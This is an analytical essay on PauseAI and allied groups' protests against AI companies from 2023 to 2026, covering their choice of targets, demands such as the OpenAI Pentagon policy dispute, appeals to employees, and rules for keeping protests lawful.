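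Gordon counted protests in thirteen countries, among them the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI counted fourteen cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. The two counts are consistent if every country had one protest except the United States, which had a second outside OpenAI in San Francisco. Neither reporter could have seen more than one or two of the protests, so both totals probably came from the organisers. Even so, the number of countries had roughly doubled in seven months.

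In London, about 20 people stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy. They chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" and called out that the future was theirs. Anthony Bailey held a sign comparing the human race to Russian roulette. DailyAI lists leaflets and sit-ins among the day's methods but doesn't say where they were used, and Gordon describes no sit-in in London.

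Much of what the protesters told Gordon was about companies. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in a speech that the way AI firms treated their workers and took other people's work to train their models had shown that the firms could not be trusted. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had lost work since ChatGPT appeared, but was protesting mainly because she feared what later models might do. Bailey thought the systems most likely to escape human control were also among the most profitable, so companies would build them unless discouraged.

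The protesters' demands required government action. Gordon reported that they wanted a freeze on new frontier models until companies agreed to thorough safety tests, in line with PauseAI's proposed treaty. The group wanted the Seoul summit to focus on setting up the international agency in that proposal, an idea Altman had also suggested.

The protesters seemed unlikely to get what they wanted from the Seoul summit, which PauseAI itself had described as a "mini virtual summit". According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the invitation list was the same as for Bletchley, but the news site Semafor reported far fewer attendees. The main result was a set of safety commitments by sixteen AI companies, not a treaty between states. This was well short of what the protesters had asked for, but it gave them commitments to hold companies to. When PauseAI protested at Google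 DeepMind in 2025, it accused Google of breaking promises made in Seoul, according to the Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*.

### Whitehall or King's Cross

On both days the London protesters chose a government site, although DeepMind's office was only a few miles away. This suited their main demand because, unlike DeepMind's managers, Parliament could restrict every company operating in Britain and ministers could negotiate with other countries. Britain had hosted the first summit and was organising the second with South Korea, so its officials had more influence over the agenda than those of most countries.

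The day of the week affected whom the protesters could reach. The October protest fell on a Saturday, when Parliament Square has plenty of tourists but few legislators, so it depended on passers-by and cameras for an audience. On the Monday of the May protest, civil servants were at work inside the department, but none of the coverage mentions an official coming out to talk.

The October request to companies was meant for AI developers' staff and their bosses, but the London group delivered it outside Parliament. At DeepMind's office, the protesters would have met people who build the models. Those employees cannot sign a treaty, but they can question their managers, support a pause publicly or resign. They might still have read about the request, but no protesters were at their office to ask for a response.

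A protest outside a company's office is also easier to explain. Elmore told The Inside View that everyone can see the protesters want the company to stop what it is doing. A protest in a park, in support of people in other cities who want a summit to take safety seriously, needs much more explaining. Her comparison of the Meta and park protests is inconclusive, because the Meta protest was also her first, and she suspected that many journalists already had complaints about the company. But it influenced her decision to protest at OpenAI next, which she chose partly because the public would more easily see who was in conflict with whom.

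## Writing a demand for one company: OpenAI, February 2024

Elmore had tried a demand written for one company, Meta, before she turned to OpenAI. On 29 September 2023, her group protested at Meta's building on Howard Street in San Francisco against the publication of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and change how it behaves. PauseAI lists the protest as "not officially PauseAI", and the press release, carried in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), identifies the protesters only as "concerned citizens".

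In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) called on Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of its model weights, take AI risks seriously and take responsibility for harms. The reason for the first demand was that users can remove a published model's safety measures and the company cannot recall the copies. DailyAI reported that one banner read "Don't open source doomsday".

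Meta could have met that demand at once. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their main models private and let customers use the models over the internet, so Meta would only have been doing what its rivals did. Outsiders could also have checked whether it had complied. The other two demands were vaguer, and Meta could have claimed to be meeting them already.

IEEE Spectrum's report on the protest, excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, included the opposing view that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy. Outside researchers can examine a published model in ways that an online service does not allow, but the same access lets other people remove the safeguards. The two sides disagree about which effect matters more, and the answer may change as models become more capable. Meta went on to publish the weights of its next main model,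 Llama 3, in April 2024. Agreeing to the protesters' demand would not have prevented it from training larger models in private.

### How the Pentagon became the subject

Elmore began planning the OpenAI protest about six weeks ahead, as a general protest against the leading AI developer. She told The Inside View that she had probably made her earlier protests too elaborate, with a news event and a lot of documentation for each. She wanted a format that volunteers could repeat without a briefing, by bringing a homemade sign. After she began planning, OpenAI made news that she could tie the protest to.

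On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policy for customers. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the two versions. The old policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed weapons development and "military and warfare" among the examples. The new one forbade customers to use the service to harm themselves or others and still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI had not announced that removal.

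OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not say whether the new rule covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the wording would allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined.

Four days after that article, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the company's work with the Pentagon in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). OpenAI was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a contest for software that automatically repairs security flaws. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with the contest. OpenAI had also held initial talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

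This was less than most people would take Elmore's phrase "Pentagon contract" to mean. But on 31 January a Pentagon official announced that the department would sign a cooperative research agreement with OpenAI in the next few months, as Roaten (2024) reported for the defence publisher Janes.

In a post the day after the protest, Elmore wrote that her protests always had a "big ask", to pause AI, and usually a "small ask", which gave reporters a topical reason to cover the event. After the Pentagon news, the small ask became undoing OpenAI's policy change. Before the protest, the host of The Inside View had asked whether she had a specific request for OpenAI. She answered that such requests felt "performative" because she knew the company would refuse, though they made her look reasonable. A listener called Max then suggested asking OpenAI to roll back its involvement with the Pentagon, and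 she welcomed the idea.

### Outside the office at half past four

PauseAI (2024) announced the protest for Monday 12 February, from 4:30 to 6 p.m., at OpenAI's headquarters. The organisers wanted to speak to employees as they left for the day. A British protest was planned for the same day at a location still to be decided, but PauseAI's list of past protests includes only the San Francisco one for that date.

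VentureBeat reported "dozens" of protesters, which is in the same range as Elmore's two earlier protests but too vague to show whether turnout had grown. Elmore had told The Inside View that turnout seemed to have plateaued.

PauseAI US ran the protest with No AGI, Sam Kirchner's campaign against building AGI at all. According to VentureBeat, both groups pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to stop working on advanced AI. Elmore had planned to use the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" ironically. Employees had posted it in November 2023 while campaigning to bring Altman back after the board dismissed him. If the company was nothing without them, she reasoned, they could change it by leaving or by objecting from inside. The organisers of the May 2023 picket at OpenAI had said they respected the company's work, but this time they said it could not be trusted.

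Elmore expected the signs to be a "grab bag", since participants could write whatever they liked about OpenAI, including the board. Mikhail Samin, a participant who had his own website arguing for a moratorium, brought a sign she had approved the day before. He became the protest's most persistent critic, but he conceded in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (Samin, 2024) that most of the signs "weren't clearly wrong". He also met three or four pro-Palestinian activists, who had come because they thought OpenAI's military work might be helping Israel.

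The small demand attracted reporters. PauseAI lists coverage by Bloomberg, ReadWrite and VentureBeat, a better result than Elmore had with the October protest in the park. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* retold VentureBeat's story. Elmore believed that most onlookers would never learn more of the message than "Pause AI". That may be true of people who walked past, but Bloomberg and ReadWrite both put the military work in their headlines, so their readers saw the small demand first. VentureBeat and The Decoder gave more space to AGI.

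### What the organisers asked for

PauseAI opened its published call with its general demand for a pause. It wrote that OpenAI was trying to build an AI smarter than humans, that hundreds of scientists were warning this could end humanity, and that tens of thousands of people had signed the open letter.

PauseAI then argued that, by Altman's own standard, OpenAI should slow down. He had told TIME that developers should slow down if models were improving in ways "that we don't fully understand", and had told the Financial Times that predicting a new model's abilities was a "fun guessing game" for his staff. PauseAI concluded that even OpenAI did not understand how its models improved. That goes a little too far, because engineers can understand why more data and computation make a model better and still be unable to predict which new abilities it will have. For safety, though, the inability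 to predict is more worrying, because a developer cannot prepare for a dangerous ability that it does not expect.

PauseAI's demand specific to OpenAI was that it "end its relationship with the Pentagon and not take any military clients". PauseAI connected this demand to the rest by arguing that OpenAI could not be trusted if it could revise its ethical and safety boundaries "out of convenience".

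The argument is roughly that OpenAI set itself a limit, then removed it without telling anyone once it got in the way of work the company wanted to do. A company that does this over military customers will probably do the same with limits on dangerous models, where the commercial temptation is greater. Its voluntary limits therefore offer little protection, and someone else has to stop it. Elmore drew that last conclusion when she told VentureBeat that "self governance is not enough" and that companies needed outside regulation.

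This argument undercuts the demand, because if OpenAI's promises are worthless, a new promise to refuse military clients would be too. In the Inside View discussion, Max gave a better reason for the demand. He thought the cybersecurity work mattered less than OpenAI's willingness to change its position unexpectedly, and that if nobody objected, the company would learn that it could go further. On this view, a protest is worth holding even if the company does not give in, because it makes limits harder to abandon.

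The organisers also never settled what would count as success. Elmore later described the small ask as rolling back the policy change. OpenAI could have restored the old wording and kept working with DARPA under a separate agreement. The published demand was much broader and would have ended the cybersecurity work and the talks about veterans. In the interview, Elmore had suggested a third version, a promise not to work on weapons, but then remembered that OpenAI had already made that promise.

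### Whether OpenAI had broken a promise

Elmore's first press release accused OpenAI of changing its charter, which sets out the company's mission and principles, when it had changed only its usage policy. She had quoted the charter while drafting and then started calling both documents the charter, and she made the same mistake in the interview. When she noticed, she spent hours correcting it wherever it had appeared, added a note to the announcement and told the protesters in their group chat. Elmore called it "the stupidest kind of mistake" and decided that her first employee would check all future publicity.

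A harder problem remained after the correction, because OpenAI may not have made any promise it could break. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in the comments under Samin's post that in a usage policy, customers make commitments to the company, which makes hardly any in return. LessWrong, for example, asks its users not to send too many automated requests, but it has never promised to turn away people who do, and has made exceptions. Samin made a similar point, that the old policy would not have stopped OpenAI from building weapons for the Pentagon under a separate contract.

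They were probably right about the legal position, but they understated how far OpenAI's own explanations support Elmore. Makanju told Bloomberg that the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out uses OpenAI considered beneficial. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old policies allowed work such as the DARPA project, and that the update was meant to make such discussions possible. So OpenAI treated the old wording as an obstacle to working with the military, whatever its legal effect. An outsider could read the ban as a statement about whom OpenAI would serve, and Makanju read it in much the same way.

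The ban had never been very firm. When The Intercept asked OpenAI the year before whether it would enforce the ban, the company would not say.

Elmore had a stronger example than the usage policy in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. She reminded VentureBeat that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and that in November it turned out it could not. The board did dismiss him, but he was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The board was meant to restrain the company's leadership, so its failure bears directly on whether OpenAI could restrain itself. Yet Elmore had kept this example out of the announcement. She had explained to The Inside View that she did not know what had happened and could not tell whether the outcome was what she wanted or the opposite. Her caution was reasonable, but it meant that the published argument relied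 on the weaker example.

A more modest version of that argument would have avoided most of the criticism. When a company can lift a limit by itself and without notice, outsiders can learn little from it about what the company will do once there is a strong reason to abandon that limit. This argument doesn't depend on the limit having been a promise or on OpenAI being a hypocrite. But it applies equally to Anthropic and Google, which were assisting with the same DARPA contest, so it supports regulating all of them, even though the evidence comes from one company.

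### What the announcement left out

The organisers wrote that OpenAI had deleted its rule against harmful uses such as "military and warfare" and "then" taken the Pentagon as a client. They did not mention the cybersecurity contest, the veterans or the remaining ban on weapons. In the discussion under Samin's post, a commenter called Jason imagined someone who knew nothing about AI safety receiving this text as a flyer. Jason thought this reader would assume the work was related to combat and, on learning the truth, would probably stop listening to the organisation and think slightly better of OpenAI.

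Samin had some evidence that this was happening. The day after the protest, he spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the Pentagon work was. All three would have gladly come to a general protest against OpenAI's race to build AGI. One of his housemates lost interest in attending after a short conversation about the details. This evidence comes from a critic's own acquaintances and conversations, so it doesn't establish how common the misunderstanding was, but it does show that the mistake was easy to make.

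He called the messaging deceptive and said he had warned Elmore about it on 31 January. She replied that she had found his criticisms confusing and taken them as a request for more detail than a short announcement could hold. Jason thought the text was significantly misleading but took no position on whether this was intentional. Elmore accepted much of his criticism. She wrote that she had been too immersed in the subject to expect readers to think of weapons, and that in hindsight she would have removed the language that implied hypocrisy. One sentence saying that OpenAI was working on cybersecurity and that the organisers feared what would come next would have been accurate and no less alarming to the people they most wanted to reach.

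### Military work and the loss of control

The announcement does not explain how work for the Pentagon increases the risk of people losing control of a superintelligent AI, and Habryka saw no reason to think it increased that risk much. He had gone to an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one, partly because he did not want his presence to count as support for a cause he saw as unrelated.

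His argument was stronger for the work that OpenAI had disclosed by February 2024. Neither repairing flaws in open-source software nor discussing suicide prevention requires a more powerful model than the company would have trained anyway. The contest might have reduced the danger slightly, since an AI that escaped control would find fewer security holes to exploit.

The experts who criticised the policy change in January were mostly worried that language models are too unreliable for military use. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the models are biased and make things up, so using them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. This is a serious objection to military AI, but it is separate from PauseAI's aim of stopping companies from building models that are too capable.

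Elmore replied to Habryka that cybersecurity was "a foot in the door" for deeper involvement later. If that involvement included weapons, it would be much more closely connected to loss of control, because a system that stopped obeying its operators could do more harm with weapons. There is also a political connection, which the organisers did not make. PauseAI's treaty would require governments to give up a military advantage, and a defence ministry that already relies on a lab's newest models has a stronger reason to refuse.

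Part of her prediction came true. At the end of February 2026 OpenAI signed a deal to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, and on 3 March a crowd picketed its San Francisco headquarters in protest, as Local News Matters (2026) reported. Just before the deal, Altman had said that OpenAI shared the limits Anthropic was insisting on in its own dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic objected above all to domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski, a leader of OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The protesters of 2024 had begged engineers to take this kind of step.

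OpenAI renegotiated the terms after the backlash. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the new language was a significant improvement on surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons, and Fortune (2026) reported that legal experts doubted how enforceable the restrictions were. Within two years, the relationship had grown well beyond a software contest. This suggests that Elmore was right to ask where the first step would lead, though it does not prove that the 2024 rewrite caused the growth, since the Pentagon's interest in the technology was rising anyway. The renegotiation also suggests that OpenAI would sometimes concede a narrow point when enough people objected, although it seems to have conceded nothing in February 2024.

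### A pause until it is safe, or no AGI at all

Elmore and Kirchner wanted different things. Elmore asked for a global, indefinite pause on the most advanced AI "until it's safe", and told The Inside View that she hoped a pause would preserve the chance of a better future with safe AGI. Kirchner did not think anyone should build AGI. He preferred research into whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, because he thought it would keep human thought at the forefront.

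Kirchner's main argument that day was about meaning. The announcement quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at all economically valuable work. Its objection is that many people value their work and do not want an AI to do it. Kirchner called the resulting loss of purpose the "Psychological Threat" and said it would apply even if AGI killed nobody. Solving the alignment problem would meet Elmore's condition for ending the pause, but it would not reduce this threat and could make it worse, because a safe and obedient AGI would probably take over more jobs than one that people were afraid to use.

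Kirchner's alternative has a similar difficulty. A simulated brain that ran faster than a biological one, and could be copied, might do most intellectual work more cheaply than living people. People could then lose their jobs to it just as they would to AGI. He would have had to explain why losing work to a simulated human mind was easier to bear than losing it to AGI.

The two organisers could still protest together because both wanted OpenAI to stop now and to stop working with the Pentagon. Elmore also had her own reasons to worry about job losses. She had told The Inside View that they cause suffering in themselves and can make society less stable, which makes other dangers harder to manage. She was also far from sure that her condition could ever be met, since alignment might be impossible.

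Kirchner, who later broke with PauseAI, made an argument that brings the two positions closer. Outside OpenAI in February 2025, he told KQED that nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever. If safety requires that kind of proof, a pause until AGI is safe would never end, and Elmore's demand would amount to Kirchner's. PauseAI asks for systems that people know how to build safely and control democratically, a standard that researchers might one day meet without proving that the systems will stay safe forever. For an OpenAI engineer working on alignment, the practical difference was that successful research could end the pause Elmore proposed, while Kirchner wanted AGI stopped even if the research succeeded.

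## Addressing the staff: OpenAI in May 2024 and Anthropic in November 2024

Protesters outside an AI company's office rarely meet the chief executives or ministers who could grant their demands. The people who walk past are mostly engineers, researchers and office staff. PauseAI US already had these employees in mind in February 2024, when it timed its OpenAI protest for the end of the working day.

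Employees can also act immediately and alone, by resigning, refusing a project or arguing with a manager, whereas a pause needs rivals or governments to agree. If enough of them resigned or refused work, the company would lose skills that it could not quickly replace. Even one departure may impress the public, because someone who helped build the models is harder to dismiss than an outside protester.

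Few employees find this easy. When Elmore complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that people were afraid to oppose AI companies, a former OpenAI employee replied that the companies had made it "cool to race forward" and uncool to say that racing could well kill everyone. The former employee had struggled with this while working there, and thought that money, status and peer pressure affected even people who believed they were immune. A protest can show employees who have doubts that people outside the company share them.

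### OpenAI on launch day

On the morning of 13 May 2024, while PauseAI groups protested in other cities, about a dozen people stood outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. According to the local public broadcaster KQED, their signs included "When in doubt, pause" and "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience". Meanwhile, the company was presenting GPT-4o in a live YouTube broadcast. The new model responded faster than earlier versions and had new audio and video abilities, including reading a person's mood from their face.

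PauseAI had chosen the date because of the Seoul summit, so the coincidence with the launch was probably luck. The launch gave reporters a topical reason to cover the protest. In February, Elmore had needed the Pentagon story for that. KQED put the launch and the protest in the same headline.

Turnout was lower than the "dozens" VentureBeat had reported in February and the 30 to 40 people in the San Francisco park the previous October. Holding the protest on a Monday morning made it easier to meet employees arriving at work but harder for volunteers with jobs to attend, which may explain part of the difference.

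OpenAI did not answer KQED's request for comment, and KQED's report mentions no conversation between a protester and an employee. Such conversations may be hard to start. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a 2026 protest against military AI outside OpenAI, where a handful of people, apparently employees, went in and out while "studiously avoiding eye contact". They may have disagreed with the protesters, or agreed but not wanted colleagues to see them stop.

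### Signs for engineers, statements for Seoul

PauseAI's spokesperson that day was Liron Shapira, who also hosts the podcast Doom Debates. He told KQED that the group hoped regulators in Seoul would set a precedent that companies have no right to release increasingly advanced AI on their own authority. He said AI was entering a stage "that nobody understands and nobody knows how to control", from which there would be no turning back. He thought the companies were only a few steps from an AI smarter than people, and he wanted more research before they took those steps.

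None of this gave engineers clear guidance. The sign was a call to resign, while the spokesperson asked regulators on another continent to set a precedent. Meindertsma added to the mismatch by saying that the 22 people in the room in Seoul were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race". If that was true, an engineer who resigned would give up a well-paid job without stopping the race.

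The two messages are compatible, since resignations might slow one company for a while or persuade politicians that the danger is real, even if only a treaty could stop the whole industry. Neither Shapira nor Meindertsma made that connection in the statements KQED published. The messages most likely differed because the spokespeople were speaking for an international protest about the summit, while the people with the signs were thinking about the company whose office they were outside.

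"Quit your job at OpenAI" also fits neither of PauseAI's usual kinds of demand. It names a company, but the company cannot grant it. Because it doesn't call for a change in policy, OpenAI could not satisfy the protesters with a small concession, as it could have in February by restoring a line in its usage policy. "When in doubt, pause" applied to more people, since an engineer, an executive or a minister could each take it as advice.

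### What a resignation can do

The sign had no room to explain what should happen after someone quits. An engineer who moves to a rival lab does little to slow the race, and the company can usually replace one who leaves the industry. Employees who already worry about the danger are the most likely to respond to an appeal to conscience, so their departure could leave a less cautious staff behind. Elmore had suggested in February that employees might object from inside instead, which the sign did not mention. But those who stay must keep objecting under the pressures that the former OpenAI employee described.

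Just after the protest, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, announced that they were leaving. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so their rift was much older than the protest, and the departures should not be attributed to the dozen people outside.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and published a post accusing AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". His resignation is a clearer example of what the protesters were hoping for. The post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

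The lost equity made Coxon's warning more credible. Fortune (2026) noted that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about the end of humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon insisted that his fears were not a marketing stunt. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already favoured regulation, agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon's departure reached far more people than any picket in 2023 or 2024, though there is no sign that a protest prompted it.

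### The protest announced at Anthropic

In a November 2024 fundraising appeal, PauseAI US (2024) wrote that its protests sometimes took place at the offices of companies "like Meta, OpenAI, or Anthropic (RSVP for 11/22!)". This invitation is the main evidence that the group planned a protest at Anthropic on Friday 22 November. The appeal did not give a time or a demand. There seems to be no turnout figure, description of the signs or press report, so it is uncertain whether the protest took place.

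A protest at Anthropic in November 2024 would probably have been PauseAI's first there. PauseAI's list of past protests up to February 2024 includes none at Anthropic. Its later list of milestones includes no protests between those of May 2024 and those of February 2025, though the group might have left out a small picket.

The date suggests a connection with a meeting in San Francisco that week. Government bodies that test AI for dangers, from nine countries and the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) there on 21 November. *2024 November SF AI Safety Summit*, posted on PauseAI's Discord server, had proposed a protest because the group had many members in the area. It also suggested contacting the ministers who would attend and trying to get China invited.

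PauseAI held an international protest that month, and one local invitation survives, *PauseAI Protest at UVic* (Trim, 2024), for the University of Victoria in Canada. Trim wrote that large AI companies were developing technologies they did not understand and "gambling with our futures". Trim also asked why China was missing from the San Francisco meeting and called for international regulation, but did not mention Anthropic. Trim planned to be there between classes and told anyone who arrived to find nobody there to hold a sign and talk to people themselves. The protesters at Anthropic may have intended to make the same general complaint, but this is a guess.

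If they did go, the organisers had separated their audiences better than in May. PauseAI US had been holding workshops where supporters wrote friendly emails to attendees of the government conference, expressing hope for a treaty. Those emails would have addressed the officials, so the protesters could have talked to Anthropic's staff about Anthropic.

### Whether to picket the careful company

Anthropic was a more controversial target than OpenAI because it has long presented itself as the more responsible company. The case against protesting there rests on that claim. Fortune (2026) summarized the reasoning as a theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so the careful company has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely. People who accept this would rather see Anthropic in the lead than OpenAI or Google. For them, protests that damaged its reputation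 or drove away its staff could make the outcome worse, and might also teach other companies that caution earns them no credit.

In her 2026 post *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"), Elmore answered people who ask why she attacks Anthropic when other companies seem worse. She called it perhaps "the most insidious AI company". She argued that a self-declared good company makes the whole industry harder to oppose, because many people will not condemn an industry that seems to include a good company. In her view, it also spreads the idea that superintelligence can be safe in the right hands, when nobody knows whether it can. If campaigners brought down every other company, she argued, Anthropic would be "the last one standing" and their effort would have helped it win the race.

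That last argument is strongest if no company can yet build superintelligence safely, because it would then matter little whether Anthropic or another company got there first. But if a careful developer has a substantially better chance of avoiding disaster, weakening it does harm, even from the standpoint of someone who would prefer that nobody built the technology. Elmore's argument about public opinion does not depend on whether a careful developer would be safer. People could think Anthropic the safest of the companies and still object that its reputation makes regulation harder to pass.

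The downside also depends on what the protesters ask for. A call outside Anthropic's office for every company to pause would not help its rivals if governments granted it, but a call for Anthropic's employees to resign might, because OpenAI and Google would keep theirs. The usual objection to protesting at the careful company is therefore strongest against calls for resignation, like those on the signs protesters carried at OpenAI in May.

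Elmore was nevertheless willing to make that appeal. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, she called him a sellout, and she later told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." But some employees are serious about safety and believe that their work reduces the danger, and a protester who starts by questioning their sincerity will probably find it harder to persuade them.

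Samin, who had persistently criticised Elmore's protest at OpenAI, took a different approach. In a post addressed to Anthropic's employees, he urged them to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics and "think for yourself". He asked whether the company's actions were consistent with the goal they believed it was pursuing. He accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and mostly failing to support SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions.

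This approach suits Anthropic's staff because many of them joined out of concern for safety. They already know that AI is dangerous, but evidence that their employer is obstructing safety laws might change their minds about working there. The approach also gives them options short of resigning, such as asking managers to explain the company's lobbying. SB 1047 would have been topical at a picket in November 2024, less than two months after California's governor vetoed it. It is unknown whether the organisers intended to raise it.

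Elmore made similar accusations in 2026. She wrote that Anthropic had twice dropped its voluntary safety commitments when it wanted to break them, and that she had heard it could not agree to a conditional pause because that would be "anti-competitive". A private agreement among rivals to stop developing a product can raise problems under competition law. Companies would be much less likely to face such problems if they publicly asked a government to impose a pause on all of them, which is closer to what PauseAI had asked them to do in October 2023.

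Coxon's resignation gives some evidence of how open Anthropic's staff are. Fortune reported that two current employees publicly supported parts of his account. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but was still working there. Protesters who repeat that AI could cause extinction are telling many of these employees what they already think. They disagree about whether it is better for Anthropic to be in the race, a question that employees who chose to work there have probably had to answer before.

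Later organisers asked less of employees. In 2026 Trazzi, the host of The Inside View, announced a march by the group Stop The AI Race from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to San Francisco's City Hall. The group invited employees of AI companies to join its call for the city authorities to enforce a pause on frontier development in San Francisco. Employees could take part without giving up their salaries or leaving safety teams short of people, and the route did not single out either company.

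More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some wanted Anthropic and other AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor. Coxon was among the protesters.

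## Keeping the protests lawful: conduct rules, sign checks and the break with Stop AI

Police arrested four people at the November 2026 protest outside Anthropic. In 2023 and 2024, PauseAI ran its protests to give police no reason to arrest anyone. Two supporters thought this was too timid and left to found a group that sought arrest.

### Eight promises and a clear pavement

PauseAI's code of conduct asks protesters to make eight promises. These include obeying the law, following police instructions that do not conflict with their rights or safety, avoiding verbal and physical aggression, and reporting anyone who breaks the code. PauseAI justifies nonviolence on practical grounds, calling violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". The last promise, "Action over doom", is to focus on solutions, which PauseAI expects to attract more people than despair.

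The code does not mention signs or doorways. PauseAI US has more detailed rules, set out in a November 2025 statement. It says volunteers must sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, and organisers consult the authorities and the building's security staff about each protest. Organisers also check the signs, and one volunteer makes sure the group does not block the pavement.

That last job matters because a protest on public land can still be unlawful if nobody can get past. The two people with a plate of brownies at King's Cross were unlikely to block the way, but a few dozen outside an office at closing time could do it by accident. Warning the security staff has little downside for a group like this, since it doesn't depend on surprise, and guards who know what to expect are probably less likely to call the police.

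The rules also protect the group's image. PauseAI notes on its values page that people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, so members must be "extra careful to not look crazy". In an early guide for organisers, it gave the same reason for telling protesters to keep their anger away from people nearby.

### The banner with dripping letters

At a London protest in 2023, PauseAI supporters carried a banner with letters that looked like dripping blood. PauseAI US would not have allowed it under its later sign rules. Its organisers want to deliver "a moral message, never a threat", so they refuse signs with words or images that someone could mistake for a suggestion of violence, such as blood. They also forbid exaggerated or figurative language that could sound like a threat.

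The blood on the banner was presumably that of AI's future victims, but an employee who saw it on the way to work could have thought it meant the staff's. The American rule is to consider how a stranger might read a sign, whatever its maker intended. Loose language also caused trouble elsewhere in the movement. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts how the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 and quickly parted with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger.

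It is unclear when PauseAI tightened its rules. Its page for the first DeepMind protest asks people to read the code before attending, but PauseAI may have added that line later. The code existed by early 2024, when PauseAI linked to it from its list of protests. The early organisers' guide, which uses a file name from October 2023 as an example, advises only that signs be legible, simple and recognisable, and does not mention blood or threats.

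Organisers in San Francisco were doing some checking by February 2024, when Elmore approved Samin's sign in advance, but she expected a "grab bag", which doesn't suggest a strict procedure. PauseAI US first clearly stated the rule against blood in November 2025, when it was distancing itself from an alleged threat and had good reason to stress its caution. The rule therefore probably dates from after the autumn of 2023. The rule may also reflect a difference between two organisations, since the banner appeared in London and the rule is American.

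PauseAI Global has since widened its rules. PauseAI says its code for the whole community forbids threats at events and online, with penalties ranging from an informal reminder to a permanent ban. According to comments under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI Global also considers attacks on people's character incompatible with nonviolence. That rule is harder to enforce, because deciding what counts as such an attack takes much more judgment than seeing whether a door is blocked or a sign shows blood.

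### Whether to block the doors

In 2024 some members proposed sit-ins at the doors of AI companies. Meindertsma and Elmore declined.

The members had a serious case for sit-ins. They believed that the companies might kill everyone within years, and a year of polite protests had won no concessions from a frontier lab. A sit-in interrupts work directly, so it has some effect even if no employee stops to talk. It also suits a small group, because even a dozen people can show their commitment by going to jail.

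Supporters of sit-ins could also point to history. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview from September 2025, Reichstadter credited civil rights protest with changing a whole country's views and leading directly to the Civil Rights Act. Stop AI, the group that he and Kirchner founded, cites Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked roads and company entrances in Britain. It says they ended new oil and gas licences there with the active support of far less than 1% of the population. This example is weaker than it looks, because the change came after voters elected a Labour government that had already promised it.

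Stop AI also relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which it takes to show that peaceful movements succeed about twice as often as violent ones, and very often once 3.5% of the population takes part, or about 12 million people in the United States. *You can't trust violence*, a 2026 post by an advocate of reducing AI risk, points out that Chenoweth studied campaigns for independence or a change of regime, so it is unclear how far her results apply to a campaign for one policy. Her results also don't show whether a protest by a dozen people in a doorway would attract or deter wider support.

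PauseAI's leaders had good reasons to expect the second outcome. Most people did not yet believe that AI might kill them, so a blockade would inconvenience them over a danger they had barely heard of. A commenter in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, compared blockading an AI office to holding a climate protest in the mid-1800s. The commenter argued that without a scientific consensus behind them, the protesters would convince no passers-by and would look like a caricature of doomsayers.

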